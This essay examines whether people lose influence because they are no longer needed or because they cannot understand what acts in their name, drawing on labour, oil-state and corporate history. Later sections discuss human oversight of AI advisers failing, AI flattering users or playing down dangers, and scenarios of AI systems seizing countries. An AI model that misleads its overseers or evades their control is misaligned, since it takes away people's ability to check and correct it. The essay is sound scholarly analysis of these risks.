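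Womack thinks the grievances workers have don't matter until the workers get "real leverage over production" (quoted in Commons Library's *Labor Power and Strategy*). To get it, they must learn how production fits together. *How Can Workers Organize Against Capital Today?* (2023) says he rejects the old phrase "the point of production" because a factory has many points, linked in a network. He wants organisers to ask about shift plans, schedules and the routes goods take in and out. Labor Notes' *Labor Power and Strategy Helps Organizers Think Seriously About Chokepoints* applies the method to Amazon, asking who writes the delivery algorithms and who repairs the robots.

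Womack's maps record only which parts of a system depend on which, so they support the comprehension account less than they may seem to. An Amazon worker needs to know that orders stop when a certain conveyor stops, not how the software chooses a shelf. Womack does think, though, that workers can come to know a new system better than the company's engineers.

One person can also work out how a whole group should use its bargaining power. During the 1936–37 sit-down strike at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, Kermit Johnson devised the plan to occupy a particular Chevrolet engine plant. The occupation tipped the balance in the strikers' favour. The other strikers had to trust his judgment and take part, but they didn't need to work out the plan themselves.

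Critics think Womack overstates the importance of workers' positions. PM Press' *Labor Power and Strategy* (2024) objects that he calls almost every job strategic, noting that employers hire every worker for some economic reason. If all positions are strategic, organisers can't use a map to decide where to begin. Katy Fox-Hodess, who studies Latin American dockworkers, raises two problems that a map of a factory would not show. Even people in the best positions may be unable to use them where unions in general are weak, and she argues that the government is more likely to step in when an industry is more strategic.

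Automation also changes where workers have bargaining power. The researcher Nantina Vgontzas argued that Amazon's AI largely cancels out its warehouse workers' positional power. The New Politics reviewer disagreed, because people still load the trucks, stow and pick the goods, and deal with faults where one machine hands over to another. Each could be right at a different time, so the workers would have to check what power they still had each time Amazon installed new robots.

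### Teaching a union about computers

In the late 1960s, local branches of Norway's Iron and Metal Workers' Union began asking their national leaders about the numerically controlled machines arriving in their factories. The leaders were also unsure what the machines would mean. According to *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009), the union turned to Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped design the programming language Simula. They applied for public research money, aiming to know at least as much as the employers did.

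The employers' association tried to move the project to an institute it preferred, and the union refused. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes the project as the first major research project in Norway that a union had run without employers.

The researchers started in January 1971 by studying the planning and control systems that factories were about to install. Nygaard soon noticed that union representatives could not see how to use this work, and he worried that the reports would go unread. That autumn the researchers began counting a report as a result only if it led the union or its members to do something.

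The researchers wrote a textbook, and union branches at four companies investigated questions of their own. One branch evaluated a new control system, and another looked at the plans for a new production building.

In 1974 the union at a tyre factory asked Nygaard for help with a new computer system, and won what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement. The agreement gave employees the right to information about the company's computer systems and a part in designing them. A national agreement followed within a year. In 1977 Norway passed the law that later helped its machine operators. It required employers to train workers in new planning systems and include them in the design. New Zealand's unions had won few technology agreements when Nygaard told a seminar there that such agreements covered 90% of Norwegian workplaces, according to *Agreements on new technology ‘still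 few’*, a 1980 newspaper report.

This is the best case for the value of learning, since the agreements came soon after the project and covered the same matters. But the unions were already strong. Their confederation had close ties to the Labour Party, which was in power when the government prepared the law, and the politician who led the bill through parliament had once been a local leader of the metalworkers. Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee, so he is not a neutral judge of its effects. The project probably taught a powerful union what to ask for, but a weak union with the same textbook might have asked for the same things and got very little.

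### A plan the company could ignore

The workers of Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, had plenty of technical knowledge but much less success. In January 1976, in response to management's intention to cut thousands of jobs, a committee of union representatives from across the company published a plan to save jobs by making different products (Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee, 1976). Its ideas included a hybrid power unit for motor vehicles and a vehicle that could run on both roads and rails. The committee later produced a road-rail bus and toured the country with it.

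The plan won support around the world, and Mike Cooley, a member of the committee, received the Right Livelihood Award in 1981. But management rejected the proposals out of hand, according to the archive MayDay Rooms. The committee had hoped for government help and had already asked the industry minister, Tony Benn, about nationalising the company, but according to MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan*, neither the Labour government nor the unions could put enough pressure on management, and the company never carried out the proposals.

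The committee had earlier beaten the same management. During a strike at Lucas's Burnley plant, it organised action at other plants that cost the company as much as possible while losing the workers as little pay as possible. *A fight for Useful Work* reports that management first insisted it would not pay a penny extra, then gave in.

The workers probably understood the company at least as well in 1976 as they had during the Burnley strike, but stopping work had become less of a threat. During the strike, the company wanted the parts they were refusing to make. By 1976 it wanted fewer workers. The managers may also have had sound commercial doubts about some of the products, but even so, the workers had no way to make them consider the plan seriously.

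### The screenwriters' two contracts

Hollywood's screenwriters could still withhold their labor when they first bargained over AI. A negotiating chart by the Writers Guild of America (WGA, 2023) shows where the talks stood on 1 May 2023, just before the writers went on strike. The guild asked the studios to agree not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts, not to count its output as source material, and not to train it on members' work. The studios rejected this and offered an annual meeting about technology.

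Three days later, the studios' negotiators said that AI required "a lot more discussion" (AMPTP, *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions*, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that they preferred to leave the subject until the next contract in 2026. Mike Schur, a member of the guild's bargaining committee, feared that by then the studios might say "we don't need you" (quoted in Reynolds, *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, 2023).

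The writers stayed out for 148 days and won most of what they wanted on AI. They had worried that a studio would have AI write a first draft and then pay a writer less to revise it. Under the new contract, a writer who receives an unpublished AI draft gets the pay and credit of the script's first writer, so the studio saves nothing on the writer's fee by starting with AI. Companies must also tell writers when they hand over AI-generated material.

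The contract also set a minimum number of writers for most series, which the studios had refused to discuss in May. The guild did not win a ban on training and, according to the WGA's summary of the contract, only reserved the right to argue that such training was already illegal. Reynolds also points out that the rule on drafts doesn't cover already published AI material.

To bargain for these terms, the writers had to know how studios paid for drafts and rewrites and how a cheap first draft could be used against them. They also had to realise that waiting three years might weaken their position, but they didn't need to know how a language model works.

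ArcaMax reported in March 2026 that studios were making fewer films and shows and that writers had less work. The guild intended to demand payment for scripts used to train AI, according to ShofHub's *Writers Guild of America Demands Compensation for Use of Their Texts* (2026). The guild kept its 2023 protections but did not win guaranteed payment. If a company licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the guild, which can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

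The two sides reached this deal within weeks and without a strike, according to Fortune (2026). Most minimum pay rates rose by 1.5% in the first year, compared with 5% in 2023. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* reports that 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 three years earlier.

Writers presumably knew more about AI in 2026 than in 2023, yet they won less on it. Their weaker bargaining position may explain this, but they also had other priorities. The WGA's summary of the new contract calls the health fund a key focus of the talks, and the companies agreed to put $280 million of new money into it. The studios also have not told writers they are no longer needed, and the contract they signed, which runs until May 2030, still does not allow AI to count as a writer.

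### Knowing one's position

To use bargaining power, people mainly need to know what the other side would lose if they stopped working, how soon it could replace them, and whether enough of their colleagues would join in. This takes some knowledge of the wider system, but much less than explaining or running it would take. The controllers knew how to direct aircraft through crowded skies but misjudged all three.

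AI could make it much harder for workers to tell whether they can be replaced. A union could count the coal in a stockpile, but it may have no way to test software that a company uses only internally. Norway's law and the writers' disclosure rules give workers some of the information they would need, but both came from unions that already had enough power to insist on them.

This information is useful to workers only while they might have some leverage. Once the employer would certainly do better without them, it will refuse any demand worth making, no matter how well they judge what to ask for.

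## States that can do without their citizens' work and taxes

Governments need things from their citizens, as employers do from workers, and according to the leverage account this is largely why people have rights against the state. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive as they came to rely on their people for money and military service, and the political scientist Margaret Levi on how much tax collection depends on people paying willingly. A king could seize some grain by force, but he would collect more if taxpayers cooperated, and they could ask for a parliament in return.

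### Revolts and mass armies

Citizens can also threaten to revolt. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why rulers who feared a revolution gave people the vote instead of paying them off. They argued that ordinary people can threaten a government only occasionally, such as when a war or a slump has weakened it. People have little reason to believe a promise of future payments made at such a time, because the ruler can break it once the danger has passed.

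Suppose people could revolt successfully in one year out of five, and the rulers pay them 10 in those years and nothing in the others. The payments average only 2 a year, so if people expect a revolution to bring them 6 a year, they will revolt while they can. Extending the vote can prevent this, because voters can then demand the payment every year, and rulers would find it hard to take the vote back.

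The threat of revolution is hard to measure, since a well-timed reform may prevent the unrest that would have revealed it. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen instead looked at revolutionary events in other countries. They found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions abroad. They also found some evidence that war led to reform, but only after 1914.

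This gives more weight to fear of revolt than von Knebel did, since crowds and strikes can threaten a government even where few people own guns. Aidt and Jensen's result also partly supports the comprehension account, because a revolution abroad may show people at home what they could do with the power they already have, even though it gives them nothing new to withhold.

Most of the evidence on soldiers is about taxes. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War later taxed the rich much more heavily than countries that stayed out. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think an argument about fairness persuaded people: if the state conscripted poor men, it should also conscript rich men's money. Conscripts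 who refused to fight could go to prison, so this was not quite a bargain. But governments needed soldiers and munitions workers to be willing, so they had a reason to listen to this argument.

They and Massimiliano Onorato later studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways had made it possible to move and supply huge armies, but long-range, accurate weapons later made such armies less useful. Many rich democracies have therefore needed fewer soldiers for decades (the United States ended the draft in 1973), and their citizens have kept the vote. Citizens evidently did not lose the vote just because they lost one source of leverage, although their governments still needed their work and taxes.

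### Governments that live on oil

Some oil states hardly need their citizens' taxes either. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the theory of the rentier state, a state funded mainly by income such as oil revenue, to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government with enough oil money could grow without taxing anyone, which made it more independent of its citizens and better able to bribe or coerce its opponents. Later writers summarized this as "no representation without taxation", a reversal of the old slogan.

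Oil states are a useful test because oil reduces a government's need for its citizens' work and taxes without obviously making the government harder to understand. A citizen of Kuwait has no clear reason to know less about her ministries than a citizen of Morocco does. If people's influence depended only on how well they understood their government, oil should make little difference to it.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with the share of its economy that had come from fuel exports five years earlier. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, and how democratic the country had been before. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower because of that reliance.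 Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the leverage account, because farming employs many more people than oil or mining and usually earns the state less.

Ross then tested possible reasons for this effect. When he added the share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%. Adding government spending reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. Low taxes seem to explain part of the effect, but much of it remains unexplained. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but didn't employ a larger share of their workers in them. Allowing for education didn't change the main result, which is weak evidence against the idea that people in oil states have less influence because they know less.

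### The dispute over the evidence

Countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways that Ross did not measure, such as how colonial powers drew their borders. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing each country with itself at different times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same kind of comparison with data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Democracy rose with resource income in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In their main model, which covered 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

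Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that oil states had become somewhat more democratic since the 1970s, but countries without oil had become much more so. Comparing oil states only with their own past hides that gap.

Andersen and Ross also argued that oil's effect had changed. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. One study they cite estimates that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross counted a country as an oil producer if its output was worth more than $100 per person, and compared how often countries became democratic.

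| | Yearly chance of becoming democratic without oil | Yearly chance with oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship without oil would have a 56% chance of becoming a democracy within 22 years, and one with oil a 29% chance. Andersen and Ross found a similar change when they used Haber and Menaldo's models and compared each country with itself over time.

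This is better evidence for the leverage account than Ross's original comparison. These countries had the same oil before and after the change, but afterward their governments received most of the money from it. Andersen and Ross admit, though, that they cannot prove the takeovers caused the change. They also estimate that oil accounts for only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

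The effect may also be mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, as Smith and Waldner argue. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, as did Indonesia, and oil revenue arguably helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Smith and Waldner suggest that oil has recently helped some new democracies last. Oil money probably helped some dictatorships survive, but it clearly doesn't make every country that has it a dictatorship.

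### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. It is still one of the world's most secure democracies. The Intelligence Curse quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden on why other countries may find this hard to copy. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a press that scrutinised them. The oil money therefore went to a government that voters could remove.

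Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom The Intelligence Curse also cites, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this. Andersen and Ross likewise say that other studies have found oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies. The vote seems to protect people even when the state has another source of money. However, the Norwegian state still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and relies on Norwegians to staff its hospitals, ministries and army, so we can't tell from Norway whether people would keep the vote if the government needed neither their taxes nor their work.

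People without the vote have fared much better in some oil states than in others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think rulers share oil money when they face a serious threat of revolt and otherwise mostly keep it.

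*Position*, which proposes token taxes, is therefore wrong to list Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Omanis are closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. Their standing also depends on the threat that won it. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that a ruler who has bought off his people can return to repression.

### Coal miners and oil workers

Research on rentier states is mostly about what governments do with oil money. In *Carbon democracy* (2009), the historian Timothy Mitchell studied the people who produce the fuel. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries depended on coal that moved through a few railways, canals and docks. Many workers handled it at each stage and could stop factories, trains and power stations by stopping the coal.

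Miners also worked in pairs deep underground, where managers could hardly supervise them, and were used to making their own decisions. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries. Strikes in Germany in 1889 shocked the new Kaiser into supporting labour reforms. In March 1890, about 260,000 people stopped work in the coalfields of England and Wales. Miners, railway workers and dockers later formed alliances that could shut down much of a country's energy supply.

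In Mitchell's account, oil gave workers fewer such opportunities. Oil takes fewer people to produce, and they stay above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines carry much of it, and a tanker can sail to another port if dockers go on strike. Energy Transition's *McJihad* (2017) describes how Winston Churchill moved the British navy from coal to oil. The only British coal that suited its ships came from South Wales, where miners were striking when he took charge of the navy in 1911. Oil also made ships faster, so strikes were not his only reason.

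*How coal and oil impact democracy differently* (Morris, 2017) summarizes Mitchell's thesis as the idea that democracy comes about when people gain "the means to withhold consent". This is close to the leverage account, but the history does not fit it neatly. Cities, political parties and literacy grew alongside the coal industry, so they could explain some of what Mitchell credits to miners. The Kaiser also stayed in power for nearly thirty years after his reforms, and both Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union ran largely on coal. Miners could stop an economy only where the state did not suppress their strikes.

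### Secrecy in oil states

A defender of the comprehension account can reply that oil also makes a government's dealings easier to hide. Andersen and Ross note that many rulers used their new national oil companies to control who received favours and to keep the dealings secret. The takeovers of the 1970s reduced governments' need for taxes, but they may also have reduced what people knew about government finances. If so, we can't tell from the change after 1980 which loss caused the damage. Norway's case doesn't separate the two losses either, because it had an inquisitive press as well as elections.

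Taxes may also help keep a state accountable by making people watch what it does. Someone who pays a fifth of her wages in tax has a reason to ask where the money goes, and she might never ask if she paid nothing. On this view, a rentier state's citizens stop watching it before they lose the power to change it.

There is probably some truth in this, but it doesn't explain enough. Exposing a ruler's secret accounts would not give his subjects any taxes to withhold. It might make them angry enough to revolt, but the result would then depend on whether soldiers obeyed him and whether workers could stop the flow of oil. Ross found that the link between taxes and democracy was strong after one year and had faded after two or three. This suggests people react to a tax rise quickly or not at all, which looks more like protest than a public slowly learning to follow its government's finances.

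### A state funded by AI and policed by machines

Iran's revolution shows how much an oil state can still need its people. The Shah had huge oil revenues and spent much of the money on his armed forces. In late 1978, oil workers went on strike and exports almost stopped. In February 1979, the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the Shah's government fell. The strikers and soldiers were a small part of the population, but the Shah could not replace them.

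Machines that could run the oil fields and police the streets would have removed both problems. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human security forces limit a government because they can refuse orders and may turn against it if it badly mistreats the communities they come from. Automated forces would do neither unless somebody designed them to. If the leverage account is right, a state that could also replace its officials and workers should be less responsive to its citizens than any oil state has been. This is an extrapolation, because no government has yet been able to do without all these people at once.

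The oil evidence comes mainly from dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, so it is weaker evidence about whether today's democracies would fail. Norway, which stayed democratic after finding oil, gives some grounds for hope. But in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote is a credible promise only because taking it back would be risky for rulers. That risk would be much smaller if nobody could revolt, strike or refuse to fire on a crowd.

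Whether AI frees a government from relying on its citizens' taxes also depends on who receives the profits. AI profits go first to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. Andersen and Ross found no sign that oil held back democracy in that earlier period. A government that taxed AI profits heavily could come to resemble a rentier state. If it could not tax them, it would still rely on taxing its citizens for as long as they earned wages.

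## Owners and rulers who depend on experts they cannot check

The law gives the owners of AI companies, and the ministers who tax them, power that the weavers never had because it does not depend on being useful. Shareholders collect dividends without working, and officials must obey a minister whether or not she has any skills. If owners and ministers lose control anyway, it may be because they cannot tell whether the people and machines acting in their name are doing what they want. The comprehension account is strongest in these cases.

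### Ministers and officials

Weber denied that being indispensable had given slaves any power, but he thought that knowledge gave officials a great deal. He was writing about modern bureaucracy, which Sager and Rosser (2021) describe in *Weberian Bureaucracy* as a professional, rule-bound hierarchy of public servants. Weber compares a bureaucracy's political master to a dilettante facing an expert, in a chapter reprinted in *Theoretical Genealogies*. The master might be a king, a parliament, an elected president, or a whole people with the right to hold referendums and remove officials.

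Officials add to their advantage by keeping secrets. Diplomats and generals sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, but Weber thought officials defended it far beyond those cases and preferred a parliament that was badly informed and therefore powerless.

Weber's example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom. His officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought an absolute monarch was in one way weaker than a constitutional king, because he learned about his government only from the officials who ran it, while a constitutional king could also learn from public criticism.

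On this view, a ruler with more legal power but less information gets less done, as the comprehension account predicts. But Weber's constitutional king does best when he agrees with an important part of the public, so he has allies as well as information. Frederick also needed noble landowners, many of whom had serfs, to serve as officers in his army. He may have known that his officials were ignoring him and decided that confronting them was not worth it.

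Weber also thought that expertise protects officials less when they are easy to replace. A monarch usually has plenty of ambitious people waiting for promotion, and an official with no private wealth can't afford to lose his job. Only officials from a class whose support the monarch needed could block him permanently. In 1899, conservative landowners who held government posts defied the Kaiser's order to vote for a canal, and he only suspended them temporarily. He needed their class's support, which protected them regardless of what they knew about canals.

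### Shareholders and managers

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made a similar argument about companies in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), Means had already sorted the 200 largest American companies outside finance by who could choose the board. Managers controlled 44% of the companies and 58% of the group's wealth. People who owned at least half the shares controlled only 11% of the companies and 6% of the wealth.

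The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned 0.34% of it, and the twenty largest together owned 2.7%. Shareholders could go to the annual meeting and cast a vote that hardly counted, stay at home, or sign their votes over to a committee the managers had picked. The managers could therefore more or less appoint their own successors. The nearest parallel Means found was the Catholic Church, where the Pope chooses the cardinals who elect the next Pope.

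Means admitted that many of his classifications were careful guesses. The legal scholars Cheffins and Bank later found that ownership of American companies had never followed a single pattern, but they still consider the separation of ownership from control a reasonable starting point.

Ignorance is not the main reason ownership is separated from control. A shareholder who understood the railway as well as its president would still have owned only 0.34% of it. Thousands of scattered shareholders also had little reason to organise, like the large groups Olson described.

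An owner with a bigger stake could act. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5% of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana when he fell out with its chairman, Colonel Stewart, over earlier transactions. Stewart refused to resign. The whole board backed him, and he sought the support of the 16,000 employees who owned shares. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers, wrote to the other shareholders and in March 1929 won 59% of all the votes. He didn't need to know more about oil than Stewart to decide that he no longer trusted him, and he had enough shares, money and prestige to act on that judgment.

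Shareholders in the Childs restaurant chain also removed their managers, whom critics accused of trying to turn the customers into vegetarians. The shareholders needed little knowledge of catering to spot that problem.

### Controlling experts without understanding their work

Economists call the owner or ruler in these cases a principal, and the person who acts for them an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies their theory of this relationship to AI. The two sides' interests may differ, the principal can't see everything the agent does, and monitoring reduces the resulting losses but doesn't eliminate them.

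Owners and rulers can keep control by dismissing experts or by setting them against one another, as kings did when they surrounded themselves with councils of specialists. Audits, like the checks in Lupia and McCubbins's model of advice, raise the chance that somebody will catch a lie. Owners and rulers can also pay experts for results.

Suppose an owner cannot judge her manager's decisions but can see whether the company makes a profit. If he does his best, the chance of a profit is 0.8. If he runs the company for his own comfort, the chance is 0.5, but he enjoys perks worth $30,000. A bonus *B*, paid only if there is a profit, will keep him honest if

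0.8*B* ≥ 0.5*B* + 30,000

so it must be at least $100,000. The owner needs to know very little about the business beyond these odds, although the bonus costs her $80,000 a year on average. If profits depend more on luck, and the two chances are 0.8 and 0.7, the bonus has to be $300,000. If the manager can fake the profits, no bonus will work.

The owner therefore does not need to understand the work if she has reliable knowledge of the results. That knowledge may be harder to get when AI does the work. A second AI can catch the first one's errors only if it makes different ones. If two AI advisers each mislead a minister one time in five, independently of each other, both will mislead her only one time in twenty-five. If they learned the same fault from the same training data, both could mislead her one time in five.

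Requiring a person to approve each decision may not help much. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that approval may become a formality unless the person can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and overrule the machine. Giving people explanations or confidence scores has not reliably improved the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that reviewers need enough time. An official approving 600 decisions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that before organisations delegate, they must determine how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee.

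The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that a system that lists the options can gain real authority even if managers still approve the choice. For example, a minister given three ways to cut a budget may never learn of a fourth.

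A minister can lose control of an AI system even if the system has no ambitions of its own. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that such a system is a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, the actions it may take and the data it relies on. If someone else sets these, the minister has lost control to that person, perhaps a contractor she has never met.

### Would truthful AI keep the powerful in power?

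Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the people at the top would keep control if AI were aligned with their interests. Wages would disappear, but some people would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. Officials would keep their formal powers. Both groups would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. He imagines a few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies, and doubts that so few people with such good advice would compete until they all lost power.

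Davidson agrees that states would have less reason to look after ordinary citizens, so he expects a small elite to hold power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In effect, he accepts the leverage account for most people and thinks that delegated understanding would protect the elite.

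Three people who co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment replied. One of them, Jan Kulveit, asked why formal power should remain real. He pointed out that the British government does a great deal in the King's name. Its tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from organisations that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over the customs and could spend the money, but the King now has very little say.

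Kulveit expects a ministry's AI to serve the ministry, leaving the minister to approve decisions without really making them. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a large institution is often more like its servant already. AI could instead be loyal to one person, such as a president, but he thinks this would be a step towards dictatorship that citizens and the rest of the state would fight. Davidson asked in reply why ministers would not see their loss of power coming and change the AI's goals.

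They also disagreed about property. Kulveit argued that if people lived on investments or state payments, they would depend more on the state to protect their rights. Davidson replied that they already depend on it completely. David Duvenaud answered that someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right for people with modest savings. Their property is safer while they can also earn a living, even if they never need to.

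David Krueger, the third author, argued that leaders might see the danger and go ahead anyway. They might accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI take over afterwards. Others would then have to take similar deals to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains, with no obviously correct way to do it. If Krueger is right, good advice would not be enough to save even the elite, because a leader could understand the problem and still be unable to solve it alone.

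Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. Companies might sell AI that flatters its users because people enjoy it, and governments might prefer AI that justifies what they already want to do. These systems could be accurate about anything a customer can check while playing down distant dangers. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts it, partly because accuracy on checkable questions might carry over to other questions, and partly because employees of AI companies would want the truth themselves. But rulers have often preferred advisers who agree with them, and they could choose AI that does the same even if truthful AI were available.

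### How kings lost their power

One commenter objected that English kings lost power by force before they gave any up peacefully. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament, and his opponents fought and executed him. James II tried again and was deposed. In France, Louis XVI was executed too. British kings peacefully gave up most of their remaining power only after these events. The commenter thought a closer parallel would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the others then surrendering, which is an ordinary AI takeover. Another commenter added that medieval kings never had the power they claimed. Nobles put up with them because a royal court was useful for settling disputes, and sometimes removed them when they became too unpopular.

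These objections are convincing, and they also weaken the example as support for the comprehension account. Charles I fell because Parliament could raise money and an army without him, not because he could not follow his customs accounts. Today's King could learn everything about the tax office and still be unable to redirect a single pound, because no official would obey him. In his interview with Wilbin, Duvenaud also asked how kings with absolute power became figureheads. This seems to have happened mostly because other people stopped enforcing their orders.

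AI could even reverse this. Frederick's decrees failed because he relied on thousands of officials to carry them out. Software that carried out the orders of whoever held the office would give a modern ruler more real power than Frederick had, provided the ruler could tell whether it was following those orders.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Kulveit based his doubts about relying on investments partly on an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Before the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats largely controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which was mainly land. They seemed perfectly placed to profit from industry because it needed huge investments. Yet Millidge argues that within a century or two they had become minor or irrelevant. He expects something similar to happen to people who hope to live on their capital in an economy run by AI.

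Part of his explanation is that landowners knew what a field could yield but not what a factory could earn. They could therefore charge a tenant farmer nearly everything he produced beyond what he needed to live. But if a plot was worth £100 a year as farmland and £1,000 as the site of a mill, a landowner might happily rent it out for £150 and leave the mill owner with £850.

Small losses of this kind compound. If the original owners start with the whole economy, keep a fraction *r* of their share in each round of growth, and regain nothing, their share after *n* rounds is *r*ⁿ. With *r* = 0.99, they have about half the economy after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks *r* has probably been below 0.5 in reality, and at 0.5 they have about 6% after four rounds.

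The wealth British aristocrats left at death does not fit this story very well. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2021) uses every available probate valuation for hereditary peers in that period. Historians had blamed the peers' decline on their attachment to land, which lost value from the 1870s. But Bond and Morton found no fall in the peers' average wealth during that slump, even relative to other people's. The serious decline began only with the Second World War.

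*A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) dated the start of the decline somewhat earlier, to after the First World War, and found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland. It also found that the peers' share of wealth fell along with that of other rich people. According to *Where Is the Middle Class?*, the richest 1% of people in England held 73% of its wealth in 1892 and 20% in 1992. The peers were therefore not much worse at keeping their money than the industrialists who had supposedly replaced them.

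According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, the average peer left more than £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. That still puts peers, on average, in the richest 1%. Their true wealth is probably higher, because the figures leave out wealth held in trusts.

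The evidence doesn't refute Millidge altogether. The records start nearly a century after industrialisation began, so they can't show what landowners had lost by then. Governments also gave peerages to very rich businessmen, whose fortunes hid some of the decline between the wars. Peers' wealth has recovered to Victorian levels after inflation, but not relative to everyone else's. British peers were also lucky, because aristocrats elsewhere lost their land outright in revolutions.

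The peers once dominated Parliament but no longer do. Bond and Morton attribute much of this change to the growth of new political parties and limits on the power of the House of Lords. This counts against Davidson's expectation that wealth helps keep its owners in power, because the peers stayed rich for generations while voters and their parties took away most of their control of the state. The peers may have fully understood what was happening, but they could not stop it.

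### Different groups, different weaknesses

Each account may be right about different people. Workers and citizens would lose control because nobody needs them, while owners and rulers would lose it because they cannot follow what is happening. This would fit the toy model in which a person's influence is only as great as the smaller of their comprehension and their leverage.

Owners and rulers don't need to understand much to control their experts, as long as others enforce their rights. Rockefeller, for example, only had to know whom to distrust. A shareholder can dismiss a manager because the courts will back her and the bank will stop accepting his signature. Charles I lost that kind of support, and understanding more could not have replaced it.

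The difference matters most when judging how much honest AI could help. Owners and rulers lack reliable knowledge of what others do in their name, and a truthful AI adviser could supply much of it. It could show Rockefeller's successors that a chairman was deceiving them, and they could vote him out. It could also tell the man whose state cut his pension why it did so, but this would not help him because he already knew the reason.

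## Groups protected though neither needed nor comprehending

British peers stayed rich after losing most of their power in Parliament, but they had property and could hire people to look after it. Infants own almost nothing, do no work and cannot understand the institutions that decide what happens to them. Both accounts correctly predict that infants have no influence, yet rich countries spend heavily on keeping them safe. People with severe intellectual disabilities are in a similar position, as are retired people to some extent, because employers no longer need them.

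These groups matter because people who fear losing influence usually fear what would happen to them afterwards. The man whose state cut his pension, for example, wanted the pension. If the powerful look after only people they need, or only people who can tell that something is wrong, all these groups should fare badly.

### Children and the end of child labour

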